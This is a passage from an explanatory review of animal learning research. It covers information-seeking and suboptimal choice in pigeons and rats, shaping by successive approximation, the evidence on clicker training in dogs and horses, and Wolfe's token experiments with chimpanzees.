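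Ajuwon and colleagues directly tested how bad news affects choice in 24 rats. Two levers each gave sugar pellets half the time, ten seconds after a press. One lever also signalled during the wait whether food was coming, and the other didn't. After pressing the informative lever, one group of eight rats heard one sound before food and a different sound before no food. A second group heard a sound only when no food was coming, and a third only when food was coming. By the end, the three groups chose the informative lever 99.8, 90 and 98.8 per cent of the time, respectively.

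The 90 per cent figure suggests that a sound signalling no food can be enough to produce a preference for the informative lever, but the silence could also have become a conditioned reinforcer, because for this second group silence after pressing that lever meant food was coming. These rats had learned the difference, since they spent 1.76 seconds with their heads in the food tray during the silence before food, compared with 0.70 seconds during the no-food sound. Information-seeking alone doesn't explain why this group took longer to develop its preference, since the sound and the silence were equally informative. Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that neither explanation, in its original form, accounts for the results.

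Rats seem more clearly interested in information when they can use it. In *Role of the medial prefrontal cortex and nucleus accumbens*, rats could check a light that showed which lever would currently deliver a reward. They checked more often when rewards became uncertain or failed to arrive. The paper interprets this as a search for information, because a light valued for its link with food would not obviously become more attractive at those times. The light helped the rats find food, as the signpost account requires.

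### Choosing less food and a reliable signal

Pigeons will also choose an option that gives them less food if it comes with a reliable signal. This is hard to explain if signals only guide pigeons to food, because they should then choose the option with more of it. Stagner and Zentall reported a strong preference of this kind in 2010, and other researchers have repeated the experiment many times.

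*Temporal context effects on suboptimal choice* (McDevitt, Pisklak and colleagues, 2024) used the standard design. If the pigeon chose the first key, the key turned white on 20 per cent of trials and food always followed, or green on the other 80 per cent and food never followed. If the pigeon chose the second key, the key turned yellow or red, and food followed half the time after either colour. The second key therefore gave two and a half times as much food. The wait was equally long after either choice, and the bird could do nothing with the information the colour gave.

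McDevitt and colleagues varied how long the pigeons had to peck before their choice took effect. Each experiment used ten birds, but some conditions used only five of them. The last column of the table gives the expected number of meals per 100 choices, calculated from the birds' preferences. A bird that always chose the better key would get 50.

| Time before the choice took effect | Wait after the choice | Choices of the 20 per cent key | Meals per 100 choices |
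|---|---|---|---|
| A single peck | 20 seconds | 92% | 22 |
| 30 seconds on average | 20 seconds | 20% | 44 |
| 1.7 seconds on average | 8 seconds | 96% | 21 |
| 4.75 seconds on average | 8 seconds | 65% | 31 |
| 35 seconds on average | 8 seconds | 6% | 48 |

The same birds gave up more than half their food or almost none of it, depending on how long they had to wait for their choice to take effect. In the 4.75-second condition, they favoured the 20 per cent key on average, but individual birds differed widely.

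The effect also appears in other designs. In *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, one option gave pigeons a signalled "jackpot" of ten pellets on 20 per cent of trials and nothing on the rest, for an average of two. The other always gave three pellets, but the birds preferred the first option. Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which six of eight pigeons strongly preferred a signalled 50 per cent chance of food to guaranteed food after a ten-second wait. In *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons* (2017), birds earned an average of 51.2 rewards over their last five sessions when the risky option had signals and 91.5 when it didn't.

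*On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* (2024) lists human gamblers, starlings, rhesus macaques and rats among the other species that have made this kind of choice. Rats are much less willing than pigeons to give up food, and several experiments found no such preference in them. According to *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (2026), goldfish choose the option that gives more food and show no attraction to information they cannot use.

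Ordinary conditioned reinforcement doesn't explain the pigeons' choice either. If food has a value of 1, white is worth 1 and green is worth 0, so the first key is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. Yellow and red are each worth 0.5, so the second key is also worth 0.5. A temporal-difference learner with accurate values would choose the second key. *Do goldfish like to be informed?* (2025) makes the related objection that, if signals explain the preference, they must be considerably more reinforcing than the food the animal gives up.

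Many researchers therefore suppose that pigeons largely ignore the bad-news signal, and *Inhibition and paradoxical choice* (2023) describes this neglect as part of most explanations. In the temporal-difference model, it would mean giving less weight to the negative prediction error when the key turns green. If the colours keep their accurate values, the first key's learned value rises above 0.5 only when errors from green get less than a quarter of the weight given to errors from white. But there is evidence that rats and pigeons learn to hold back when they see such a signal, so they seem to notice it, though they may still give it little weight when they choose.

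Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*, suggest that pigeons compare how well each option's best signal predicts food and pay little attention to how often that signal appears. White signals a 100 per cent chance of food and yellow 50 per cent, so the bird chooses the key that sometimes turns white. The preference survived when food followed the good signal only 80 per cent of the time. Stagner and Zentall proposed that the contrast matters, because white raises the bird's chance of food from 20 per cent at the time of choice to 100 per cent, while yellow and red leave its chances unchanged. Neither idea, as it stands, explains why a longer choice period should reverse the preference.

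McDevitt and colleagues had predicted this reversal with their Signal for Good News model, which extends delay reduction by giving extra reinforcing power to signals that food is coming when the outcome would otherwise be uncertain. The model has no adjustable parameters, and its predictions correlated at 0.96 with the average preferences in the five conditions. In Cunningham and Shahan's information-based model, birds with little time to choose judge the options mainly by how well their signals predict the timing of food, and the amount of food matters more when choosing takes longer. This model can also fit the results, but only with parameter values quite different from those that fitted earlier experiments.

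Pigeons may instead be using a rule that works well outside the laboratory. Ajuwon and colleagues describe a proposal by Vasconcelos and others that a foraging animal would give up as soon as it learned that a hunt had failed, so it leaves out the time after bad news when comparing options. Suppose a pigeon ignores the 20-second waits after green. If its choice takes effect at once, the first key gives food once per 20 counted seconds and the second once per 40. With a 30-second choice period, the first key gives food once per 170 counted seconds and the second once per 100, so the second is better. This rough calculation leaves out the pauses between trials, but it suggests that a bird could reverse its preference without valuing either colour differently.

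The pigeons' choice resembles a sacrifice test, since they give up food even after long experience of both options. But it is not good evidence that they want to see white for its own sake, because food always followed white, and a bird could give up food because it misjudges how much food each key yields. It would also be odd for a pigeon that wanted white for its own sake to lose almost all interest when it had to wait half a minute for its choice to take effect, although a delay can reduce the value of any reward.

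### What each account has trouble explaining

The strengthening account is hardest to reconcile with the pigeons that moved away from the side where a light had appeared. Its supporters can say that the light was both a reward and a clue, and that the clue had the larger effect. This is possible, but it makes the rewarding effect hard to detect. The signpost account easily explains both that result and why extra flashes don't make a wait more attractive. But to explain observing responses and the choice of less food, its supporters have to add that animals seek information even when they can't use it. The sign then attracts the animal for some reason other than the amount of food it leads to, which is close to what the account was meant to avoid.

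Prével and colleagues tested the signpost account with a stimulus that appeared after the reward. They told 50 people that their session would last 180 minutes unless they earned time off. In the main version, 12 mouse clicks took three minutes off the session, and a coloured disc then appeared for half a second. Two other versions were designed so that the disc was not the best predictor of the next gain. When people could later click for the disc alone, it still acted as a reinforcer. A stimulus that follows a reward is a poor guide to it, so this result supports the older view that pairing a stimulus with a reward is enough to make it a reinforcer. But each version had only ten participants, and people may have taken the disc as a sign that they had succeeded.

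Pigeons also work for signals even where the signals never lead to food. Behaviorist Book Club gives the abstract of an experiment that alternated between two tasks. In one, coloured lights led to food. In the other, pecking produced only half-second flashes of the same lights. Two pigeons generally kept pecking in the second task for more than 300 sessions. They had plenty of time to learn that the flashes brought no food there, so it is hard to see how the lights were useful as signs of food. The strengthening account explains the pecking more easily, because the lights still led to food in the other task and could keep their learned value.

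Some evidence fits both accounts. Williams and Dunn (1991), in *Substitutability between conditioned and primary reinforcers in discrimination acquisition*, gave pigeons food for only some of their correct choices. When the other correct choices produced a stimulus that had accompanied food, the birds made fewer errors and needed less food to learn the task. The stimulus may have rewarded those choices, or it may have shown the birds that they were correct.

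In a 2008 lecture, *Choice, Conditioned Reinforcement, and the Prius Effect*, Fantino took a position between the two accounts. He argued that a stimulus reinforces behaviour, but only when it signals an improvement in the animal's prospects of reward. This explains why good news reinforces behaviour better than bad news and why extra flashes during a fixed wait add nothing. It doesn't easily explain why people worked for a disc that appeared after the reward, when their prospects had already improved.

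## Shaping by successive approximation and the clicker

The pigeons and rats in these experiments mostly repeated simple actions, such as pecking a key or pressing a lever. Trainers often want an action that the animal has never performed, and they can't reward a dog for touching a traffic cone if it never goes near one. They solve this by shaping. The trainer first rewards whatever the dog already does that comes closest to the target action. Once the dog does this often, the trainer stops rewarding it and rewards only something closer.

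Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *The click is not the trick*, list the steps they used with shelter puppies. A puppy first earned food for touching the trainer's palm with its nose while the palm held food, then for touching the empty palm. Next it had to touch a ball in the trainer's hand, then the ball attached to a cone she was holding, then the ball and cone on the floor, and then the cone itself. The trainer then stood up and moved further and further from the cone, until she was almost six metres away.

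Shaping depends on variation. A puppy that has learned to touch a palm doesn't touch it the same way each time, and some of its movements are closer to the next step than others. Withholding the reward adds to this variation. Feng, Howell and Bennett (2016) note in *How clicker training works* that when a familiar action stops earning a reward, animals usually perform it more often for a short time before it fades. They also tend to try other things. If the trainer raises the requirement too quickly, nothing the puppy tries will earn food and it may give up, but waiting too long gives it a lot of practice at a step it will later have to abandon. Engineers named the shaping bonuses they add to a learning program's rewards after this procedure.

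### A rule for raising the requirement

Trainers usually decide by eye when to ask for more, but experimenters need a rule they can apply to every animal. Gilchrist and colleagues used one to teach puppies to sit for longer. A puppy initially had to sit for one second. The requirement rose by three seconds after three successful sits in a row and fell by three seconds after two failures in a row. If each sit were an independent attempt, a puppy that succeeded about 60 per cent of the time at a given level would be as likely to move up as down.

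A percentile schedule, which the psychologist J. R. Platt introduced in the 1970s, sets the requirement from the animal's own recent behaviour. The trainer keeps a record of the last m responses and chooses w, the proportion of responses that should earn a reward. The next response earns a reward if it exceeds the k-th lowest value in the record, where

k = (m + 1)(1 − w)

Suppose a trainer wants to reward 40 per cent of a dog's sits and keeps a record of the last nine. Then k = (9 + 1)(1 − 0.4) = 6, so the next sit must last longer than the sixth-shortest in the record. If the nine sits lasted 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 3.0, 3.7 and 4.5 seconds, listed by length, the dog must sit for more than 2.6 seconds. A 3.3-second sit earns a reward and replaces the oldest sit in the record. If the oldest was the 1.2-second sit, the requirement rises to 3.0 seconds. If the dog then sits for only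 1.4 seconds and the 3.7-second sit drops out, the requirement returns to 2.6 seconds.

The formula works because nine past sits leave ten possible positions for the next one: below the shortest, between any two neighbours, or above the longest. If the dog's behaviour isn't changing, the next sit is equally likely to fall in any of them. Four of the ten are above the sixth-shortest sit, so the dog has a 40 per cent chance of earning a reward. A dog that is improving will earn rewards more often than this until its last nine sits reflect the improvement. With w = 0.2, k would be 8 and the dog would have to sit for more than 3.7 seconds, which it had done only once in its last nine attempts.

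The schedule keeps the requirement within the dog's recent range, so a bad spell doesn't leave the dog facing an impossible task. But the trainer must be able to rank responses on a single scale, such as duration, force or distance. The schedule can't determine whether looking at a cone or touching a ball is closer to touching the cone. Where such a scale exists, a computer can apply the schedule, and researchers have also shaped rats by algorithm.

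### Whether abandoned steps keep any value

Some early steps remain part of the finished behaviour. A dog has to approach a cone to touch it, so approaching still leads to food and should keep its learned value. Touching the trainer's palm is different, because the puppy no longer needs to do it and the trainer no longer rewards it.

A simple learning model predicts that even this step will keep some value. Suppose touching the palm has a learned value of 0.9 when the trainer stops rewarding it, and each unrewarded touch removes a fifth of the remaining value. After five such touches, the value is about 0.29. By then the puppy has learned that touching the ball earns a reward, so it stops touching the palm. The palm's value stays at 0.29 because there are no more unrewarded touches to lower it. If the trainer later stops rewarding the ball too, its value falls at the same rate, from 0.9 to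 about 0.24 after six touches. A puppy that always chose the action with the higher value would then go back to the palm.

Psychologists call this return of an old response resurgence. In a typical experiment, a rat first earns food by pressing a lever. The experimenter then stops rewarding lever presses and rewards a different response, and finally rewards neither. The rat usually starts pressing the lever again. An animal that has lost its reward may try anything, so careful experimenters add a second lever that has never produced food and check whether the rat presses the original one more.

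The old response can return for reasons other than a leftover value. The rat may have learned that pressing the lever isn't rewarded while another response is. When the other response also stops being rewarded, the rat is in a new situation and may press the lever again, much as an extinguished response can return in a new place. This explanation fits better with cases in which the animal had completely stopped making the old response before the new one was first rewarded.

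On either account, the old response comes back because it once led to food, and it fades again if no food follows. Resurgence is evidence that shaping leaves earlier learning partly intact, but not that the puppy now wants to touch the palm for its own sake.

### From Skinner to Pryor

A trainer who is shaping a quick movement has to reward it before the animal does something else, which is hard to do with food. Skinner discussed this problem in a 1951 *Scientific American* article, which *Function matters* (Dorey and Cox, 2018) identifies as the first for the general public to recommend a clicker. He preferred a sound because an animal can hear it from a distance and whichever way it is facing, and he suggested using a toy noisemaker called a cricket. He advised pairing the sound with food before training began, which trainers now call charging the clicker.

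In 1952, a reporter from *LOOK* magazine brought Skinner a Dalmatian and challenged him to make it run up a wall. Within 20 minutes he had trained the dog to jump up the wall, using a camera flash in place of a click.

Keller and Marian Breland had already taken operant conditioning into commercial animal training when they started Animal Behavior Enterprises in 1947. Karen Pryor, a dolphin trainer who later worked with dogs, learned the method from a manual by Ron Turner and brought it to pet owners in her book *Don't Shoot the Dog!*. It became popular in the early 1990s, according to Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues (2020), in *What's in a Click?*

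Trainers differ on what the click does. Feng, Howell and Bennett (2017), in *Comparing trainers' reports of clicker use to the use of clickers*, analysed 13 interviews with dog trainers, seven books and five websites. Most sources recommended the clicker for teaching new behaviour, and many said the dog no longer needed it afterwards. Only a few described the click as a reinforcer. Others treated it as a sign that food was coming or as a way to show the dog which action the trainer wanted.

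### Reward, marker or bridge

The laboratory evidence for an immediate signal comes from experiments with delayed food. In 1948, Grice taught rats to choose between black and white. Feng and colleagues report that rats needed a median of 20 trials when food came immediately, 580 when it came five seconds late, and 155 when it came five seconds late but a signal for food came immediately. The signal removed most of the delay's effect, but this result alone doesn't explain how.

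Pryor proposed that a click could work as a conditioned reinforcer, as a bridge between the action and the food, or as a marker. As a marker, it would draw the animal's attention to what it has just done, making the action easier to remember when food arrives.

Psychologists use "marker" and "bridge" more narrowly than trainers do. As Dorey and Cox explain, a marker in the laboratory is a surprising stimulus with no special connection to food, and should help the animal remember right and wrong responses equally well. A trainer's click is familiar, regularly comes before food and follows only right responses. A laboratory bridge works best when it lasts for the whole delay between response and reward, but a click is over almost at once.

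Both effects have some support. Thomas and colleagues reported in 1983 that rats in a T-shaped maze learned which way to turn in fewer trials when a noticeable event, such as a sound or a light, followed every turn, right or wrong. In 1982, Rescorla found evidence for bridging. He paired a short sound and a long sound with food equally often, then used them to fill the gap between a light and food. Pigeons pecked the light more when the longer sound filled the gap. But they got the food whether or not they pecked, so the result may not apply to a dog that has to earn its food.

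Cronin's 1980 experiment with pigeons tested marking against conditioned reinforcement. Dorey and Cox describe a two-key task in which a correct peck brought food after a minute and an incorrect peck brought a minute's wait without food. In the crucial condition, one colour (say, red) appeared immediately after a correct peck and another (say, green) appeared just before the food. After an incorrect peck, green appeared immediately and red appeared at the end of the minute.

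Every peck was therefore followed by a light, so marking can't explain why the pigeons pecked the wrong key more often. Green had come just before food, and it now reinforced the pecks that produced it. A temporal-difference learner could make the same mistake if it had a single value for each colour, because green sometimes came just before food and red never did. The pigeons got less food by pecking for green, but they may not have connected the missing food with a peck they had made a minute earlier.

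In 1991, B. A. Williams tested all three functions with rats. White noise meant that pressing the left lever would produce food, and a light meant that pressing the right lever would, but the food came only after a delay. In the marking condition, a brief tone followed every press, correct or incorrect. In the bridging condition, a tone also followed every press but lasted for the whole delay. In the conditioned reinforcement condition, the tone followed only correct presses. Rats in this last condition learned in the fewest trials. The marking and bridging groups did no better than rats that got delayed food without a tone.

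This result suggests that a signal helps when it separates right responses from wrong ones. Feng and colleagues are cautious about the result because it conflicts with earlier reports of marking, and because Williams's tone might have been less noticeable than the events in those experiments. They also point out that when training began, the rats had never heard the tone followed by food, so at first it could not have been a conditioned reinforcer. A supporter of the signpost account could add that a tone that follows only correct presses shows the rat which lever leads to food, whether or not the tone is a reward.

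### Whether a click speeds up training

Pryor claimed that dogs trained with food alone are often eager but learn slowly because they lack the clear signal of the click. In the controlled studies, however, animals trained with clicks and food have rarely learned faster than those trained with food alone.

Much of the early evidence came from horses. McCall and Burgin (2002) gave 48 horses 90 trials of lever pressing over three days. Half heard a buzzer before getting grain, and half got only grain. Dorey and Cox report that the buzzer had no observable advantage in training. In 2004, J. L. Williams and colleagues taught 60 horses, in six groups, to touch a traffic cone with their noses. Horses trained with a clicker and food did not learn faster than those trained with food alone.

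Smith and Davis (2007), in *Clicker increases resistance to extinction but does not decrease training time*, tried a similar task with 35 pet basenjis in their own homes. They first paired the click with food up to 20 times for 18 of the dogs, and gave the other 17 about as many pieces of food without clicks. They then shaped all the dogs to touch a cone when the trainer said "touch". At first, a dog only had to look at the cone. Later it had to touch the cone when the trainer pointed and spoke, and finally when she only spoke. If a dog failed to respond within a minute, the trainer went back one step for a single trial.

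The dogs that heard clicks needed about 52 trials to learn the task, compared with 62 for those that got only food. The difference was not statistically significant, though an experiment of this size could easily have missed a modest benefit. In the next stage, where the dogs got a reward for about half their touches, the two groups needed almost exactly the same number of trials.

Chiandetti and colleagues (2016) trained 51 dogs to open a bread box by pushing up its handle with their muzzles. Some heard a click before food, some heard the word "bravo", and some got food alone. Dorey and Cox report that the three groups later needed similar numbers of trials to open a slightly different box.

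Gilchrist and colleagues ran larger experiments with shelter puppies between 8 and 22 weeks old, which were unlikely to have had much training. One group got food alone, another heard the unfamiliar word "chee" before food, and another heard a click before food. Before training began, each puppy in the two signal groups heard its signal paired with hot dog 20 times. The table gives the average delay before food, which coders measured from videos of about a dozen puppies in each group.

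| Task | Puppies | Delay with food alone | Delay with word | Delay with click | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting for longer periods | 89 | 3.1 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 2.5 seconds | Food alone did better than the word. The click did not differ significantly from either. |
| Touching a cone at growing distances from the trainer | 75 | 3.0 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 4.0 seconds | No significant difference |
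| Touching particular blocks in a row of five | 90 | 1.2 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 1.3 seconds | No significant difference |

The cone and block tasks were meant to favour the clicker, since trainers recommend it for work at a distance and for precise movements. In the sitting task, the trainer threw a different treat after every sit, including a failed one, to draw the puppy away and start the next trial. Puppies in the food-only group therefore got food after both successes and failures, and a click could have made the difference between the two clearer. But the experiments had enough puppies to detect only medium or large effects, so a small benefit remains possible.

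Other results are mixed. Gilchrist and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Dorey, Blandina and Udell in which puppies learning to stay made more progress with food alone than with a clicker, while puppies learning to wave did equally well either way. Langbein and colleagues found in 2007 that dwarf goats learned to match shapes in fewer trials when a tone preceded their water, but these goats also heard a different tone after mistakes.

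Some studies compared clicks with words instead of with food alone. Piglets learned to fetch in fewer trials with a clicker than with a word, but later the piglets trained with the word made more correct choices between objects. *Is Clicker Training More Effective Than Verbal Cues With Shelter Dogs?* (Culbreth, 2013) cites a 2009 experiment by Wood in which shelter dogs learned in fewer minutes with a click than with a spoken signal. Neither result establishes that a click adds anything to food, because the word may simply be a poor signal.

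Pfaller-Sadovsky and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from a review of 34 studies, 16 of them with dogs and 10 with horses. They combined six studies, with 23 animals in total, and found a medium effect of clicker training. Their measure, Tau-U, compares observations made before training with those made during it. If 18 out of 20 comparisons favoured training and two went the other way, the basic value would be (18 − 2)/20 = 0.8. The combined value was 0.77, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The review is good evidence that a programme of clicks and food changes behaviour. But it can't separate the effect of the clicks from that of the food, because the animals had received no training during the earlier period.

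### When a click has something to add

In most of the controlled comparisons, the animals got food soon after the right response, when a click helps least. In the model with a fading record of recent actions, if food comes two steps after the response, adding a click after the first step raises the response's credit only from 64 to 80 per cent. The increase is much larger if food comes ten steps after the response.

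Delaying food by a second can affect whether dogs learn. In one laboratory task, 60 per cent of dogs learned when food came immediately, but only 25 per cent when it came a second late. When an immediate signal preceded the late food, 40 per cent learned. Trainers would expect a signal to make up for part of the delay in this way.

But the delay can't explain all the negative results. In two of the experiments by Gilchrist and colleagues, food took about three seconds to reach the puppies even without a click. Smith and Davis say the horses in the 2004 cone study got food five seconds after the click, and the click still did not help. It is also hard to know how typical these delays are, because 20 of the 34 studies in the 2020 review did not clearly report the time between the conditioned reinforcer and the food.

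Animals in the food-only groups may also have had signals that food was coming. Smith and Davis noticed that dogs in both groups seemed to watch the trainer's hand move towards the bowl. If the hand always moves before food arrives, its movement could become a conditioned reinforcer without anyone intending it. The experiment would then compare a click plus a hand movement with a hand movement alone. This would explain why the click added so little in training, and suggest that it might be more useful when the dog is looking away from the trainer.

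### Clicks without food

Three of the training studies also used the withdrawal test. McCall and Burgin's horses stopped pressing the lever about equally soon with or without the buzzer. The clicker made no difference to extinction in the 2004 horse study either.

When Smith and Davis stopped giving the basenjis food, the clicker group still heard a click after each touch. These dogs took about 41 trials to reach ten consecutive failures to respond, compared with 26 for the other dogs. Excluding the final ten failures, the counts were roughly 31 and 16.

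The dogs may have kept working because the clicks were rewarding. But the clicks also made the test more like training, as in Bugelski's experiment with rats. In the previous stage, the dogs had heard a click only when food was coming, so a click after every touch gave them a reason to expect food. The other dogs no longer saw the trainer's hand move towards the bowl, which may have helped them notice that the food had stopped. Smith and Davis decline to choose between these explanations. The clicker dogs lasted longer, but they also stopped, so the result doesn't suggest that the click had become a lasting end in itself.

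Trainers disagree about whether food should follow every click in ordinary training. Some leave it out at times, arguing that the click can take its place and that unpredictable rewards make behaviour more persistent. Others argue that the dog will stop trusting the click. Peiris and colleagues (2022), in *Some detrimental effects of conditioned reinforcement on the maintenance of dog behavior*, compared the two practices by switching two dogs back and forth between them. When food followed only some of the clicks, the dogs performed the behaviour less regularly and less accurately, and its form changed. They also refused more often and did more unwanted things.

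Peiris and colleagues attribute this to the click's role as a cue. A dog that hears a click stops what it is doing and goes to collect its food, so a click without food interrupts the behaviour for nothing. The pigeons that completed 30 stretches of pecking for one meal didn't have this problem to the same extent, since a brief light on the key did not send them to an empty feeder. Two dogs are too few to settle a dispute among trainers, but other evidence also supports giving food after every click. A thesis by Wennmacher, which Pfaller-Sadovsky and colleagues include in their review, found that dogs learned slightly better when food followed every click than when it followed every second click. Another experiment found that leaving out some of the food did not improve training, and that dogs trained this way showed signs of a more negative mood.

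### Are clickers conditioned reinforcers?

Dorey and Cox conclude that published research has not shown the clicker to be a conditioned reinforcer in animal training. Feng and colleagues think it most likely is one, as long as the trainer has paired it with food often enough and keeps doing so. They rely mainly on laboratory experiments with rats, pigeons and monkeys, in which signals for food increased responding, slowed extinction or were used to teach new responses. Their table of these experiments contains no negative results. Smith and Davis, however, cite a 1954 experiment in which Melching found that a signal did not affect the rate of extinction in rats.

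Only McCall and Burgin tested whether a signal could teach a new response in a training setting. After lever presses had stopped producing food, they let their horses push a flap that sounded the buzzer but delivered no food. Horses that had heard the buzzer before grain pushed the flap more than the others. Feng and colleagues note that the difference lasted for the first 30 minutes but was gone in a second half-hour session. A learned value that fades without food would produce this pattern.

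Dorey and Cox object that the horses may have been carrying over an old response, since they pushed both the lever and the flap with their noses. This objection is weakened by the control horses, which had also earned grain by pushing the lever and also heard the buzzer when they pushed the flap, so both groups should have carried over the old response. The objection has more force if the buzzer reminded the experimental horses of pushing the lever, since only they had heard it during lever training.

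Dorey and Cox also suggest that the click may work mainly as a cue to collect food. Clicker training would then be a two-link chain in which the dog's action produces the click and its trip to the bowl produces the food. By the end of the pairing stage, all the basenjis in the clicker group went to the bowl when they heard the click, before the trainer's hand moved. But this doesn't rule out conditioned reinforcement, because in a chained schedule the same signal can reward the response that produced it and prompt the next one.

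Much of the disagreement is about how far laboratory results apply to pets. The rats that learned to press a lever for a click were hungry, and Skinner had given them 60 pairings. The dogs and horses in training studies were usually on normal meals and had 20 pairings or fewer before training began. Similar sounds reinforce rats' behaviour, so Feng and colleagues are probably right that a well-trained click can reinforce a dog's. But as Dorey and Cox point out, nobody has shown that this is why clicker training works. They propose testing the click alone with a very different response, such as pulling a rope, and repeating Williams's comparison of the three functions using clickers and ordinary training tasks.

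## Tokens that chimpanzees, monkeys and pigeons earn and spend

Unlike a click, a token lasts, so an animal can save it, lose it to a stronger neighbour or exchange it for food. Tokens can therefore provide evidence that clicks can't, because an animal that valued tokens for themselves might collect more than it could use or refuse to spend them.

*Token Reinforcement* (Allen and Kupfer, 2023) defines a token as an object or symbol that can be exchanged for goods or services. A token economy combines a list of actions that earn tokens with a menu of rewards that tokens buy. In the 1960s, Ayllon and Azrin set one up for long-term psychiatric patients at Anna State Hospital in Illinois, who earned tokens for working, looking after themselves and attending activities. According to Hackenberg's *Token reinforcement* (2018), the patients could exchange their tokens three times a day for things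 like cigarettes, snacks and passes to leave the hospital.

### Earning, opening the exchange and spending

Every token economy has three schedules. The token-production schedule is what the animal must do to earn a token. The exchange-production schedule is what it must do, or how long it must wait, before it can spend any. The token-exchange schedule is how many tokens it must exchange for each reward.

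Suppose a pigeon earns a token for every ten pecks and can spend its tokens once it has five. It then pecks once to exchange each token for a few seconds of grain. The bird makes 50 pecks to earn the five tokens and five more to spend them, so each helping of grain takes 11 pecks.

If the bird needs ten tokens, at 10 pecks each, before it can spend any, it makes 100 pecks before the exchange opens. It then gets ten helpings, so each helping still takes 11 pecks. If it needs only five tokens but each takes 20 pecks, it also makes 100 pecks before the exchange opens, but each helping takes 21. Hackenberg therefore advises people who run token programmes to raise the exchange requirement before they raise the work required for each token.

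This is also how tokens differ from the lights in a chained schedule, which signal only how close the food is. A pigeon with five tokens can also tell how much food it will get.

### Wolfe's chimpanzees

In experiments published in 1936, John Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees at the Yale Laboratories of Primate Biology to put poker chips into a vending machine, which delivered a grape for each chip. Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), an article for general readers, says the chimpanzees were at first less interested in the chips than in their toys. Once they could buy grapes, three females who shared a cage scrambled for the chips and stole them from one another.

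Wolfe also gave the chimpanzees brass slugs, which fitted the slot but bought nothing. The first time he threw chips and slugs on the floor together, the chimpanzees grabbed the slugs as eagerly as the chips. Within a few days, all of them could tell the difference, and the three females left the slugs alone. The slugs served as a control, as the unpaired sound does in a new-response test, by showing how much the animals wanted any small object they could put in the machine.

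Wolfe built a second machine, with a heavy handle, to find out whether the chimpanzees would work for chips. Each lift of the handle earned them a grape at first and a chip later. According to *Natural History*, they worked as readily for chips as for grapes, but did not work for slugs.

Cowles followed this work in 1937 with a monograph on food tokens as incentives for learning. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite both Wolfe and Cowles as evidence that chimpanzees can relate a token to the value of a food and respond similarly to the token and the food.

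Skinner disputed some writers' view that the vending machine experiment was evidence that chimpanzees could use symbols. In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 21*, he says he conditioned a rat to do much the same thing, to show that operant conditioning was enough to explain the behavior. Later experimenters trained rats to press levers for marbles that they could exchange for food. These results make it harder to argue that an animal must understand that a chip stands for a grape before it will work for the chip.

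### Waiting to spend, and choosing the right chip

The chimpanzees differed in how long they would wait to spend their chips. Velt worked hard if he could spend each chip immediately, but stopped when he had to wait an hour. A six-year-old male called Moos and a female called Bimba kept working for chips they couldn't spend until the next day.

Moos was much less patient once he had put a chip in the machine. When Wolfe delayed the grape by several minutes, Moos reached into the food cup, found nothing and shook the machine. The overnight wait may have been easier because he could see that he still had his chips, whereas during the shorter delay he had neither chip nor grape. But he had also learned to expect a grape immediately after putting in a chip, so he may have been reacting to a machine that seemed broken.

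Wolfe then tested whether the chimpanzees' choice of chip depended on what they needed. *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* (DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which three chimpanzees chose between yellow chips, which bought water, and black chips, which bought peanuts. Wolfe first deprived them of either food or water for 16 hours, switching between the two every two days. All three generally preferred the chips for whatever they lacked. Other chimpanzees had even stronger preferences when they had gone 24 hours without one reward but had been able to fill up on the other.

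A chimpanzee would choose this way if it valued each chip for what it buys. But with enough practice, it could also learn to take yellow chips when thirsty and black ones when hungry without thinking about water or peanuts. It would then have two stored values for each chip, one for when it is thirsty and one for when it is hungry.

An incident reported in *Natural History* is harder to explain this way. In another part of the work, the chimpanzees could exchange a chip for a ride back to the home cage on the experimenter's shoulders. Bula, one of the females, was buying grapes when the experimenter put a white rat on the floor beside her. She edged around it, grabbed one of the ride chips, put it in the slot by the door and jumped on his back. If she had never met a rat in the room before, she couldn't have learned a separate value for the chip in that situation. She seems to have known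 what the chip would get her. But this happened only once, and the account comes from a magazine meant to entertain its readers.

### Moos and his 185 chips

*Natural History* reports that Moos once earned 185 chips in ten minutes by lifting the 18-pound handle, or about one every three seconds. He brushed each chip to the floor and lifted the handle again without picking any up. When Wolfe gave him 30 chips before he started, he lifted the handle only 13 times in ten minutes. Repeated tests gave similar results, and when Moos started with no chips, he almost always lifted the handle at least 100 times.

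The magazine's figures are best treated as a second-hand report, because the article appeared 11 years after Wolfe's monograph and the summary by DeFulio and colleagues does not include them. In the magazine, red chips bought water and yellow chips bought the ride home, but DeFulio and colleagues say that yellow chips bought water. The two accounts may describe different experiments.

Moos could save chips for the next day, and getting extra ones took only the effort of lifting the handle. So even if the figures are right, the 185 chips may not have been hoarding, though they look like it. He also showed little interest in the chips as objects, unlike the raccoon that the Brelands trained to deposit coins, which would not let go of them. To tell whether he was hoarding, one would need to know how many chips he later spent and whether he kept any when he could have bought grapes.

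The 13 lifts suggest that Moos had a limited use for chips. Wolfe proposed that a chimpanzee becomes less willing to work as its pile grows. This would also explain why Moos and Bimba worked fastest at the start of each test and then slowed down.

But the size of the pile can't be the whole explanation. In the test where Moos earned 185 chips, he must have had 30 within about 100 seconds, since he worked fastest at the start, and he went on to earn another 155. When he was given 30 chips for free, he earned only 13 more before stopping.

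Moos may have tended to keep lifting the handle quickly once he had started. The free chips may also have taught him that he could get chips without working. Allen and Kupfer describe tests at Anna State Hospital in which staff stopped giving tokens or gave them regardless of what patients did. The tests showed that the patients' work depended on getting tokens for it. Hackenberg adds that people and animals value earned tokens more than free ones. If this was true of Moos, 30 free chips should have satisfied him less than 30 earned chips, which makes his sudden loss of interest more puzzling.

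The drop doesn't show whether Moos wanted the chips for themselves. If he wanted them only to get grapes, 30 might have been enough for one day. But he could also have wanted them for themselves and cared less about getting more once he had 30, just as a hungry animal wants its first grape more than its thirtieth. The result does count against the idea that his desire for chips was unlimited.

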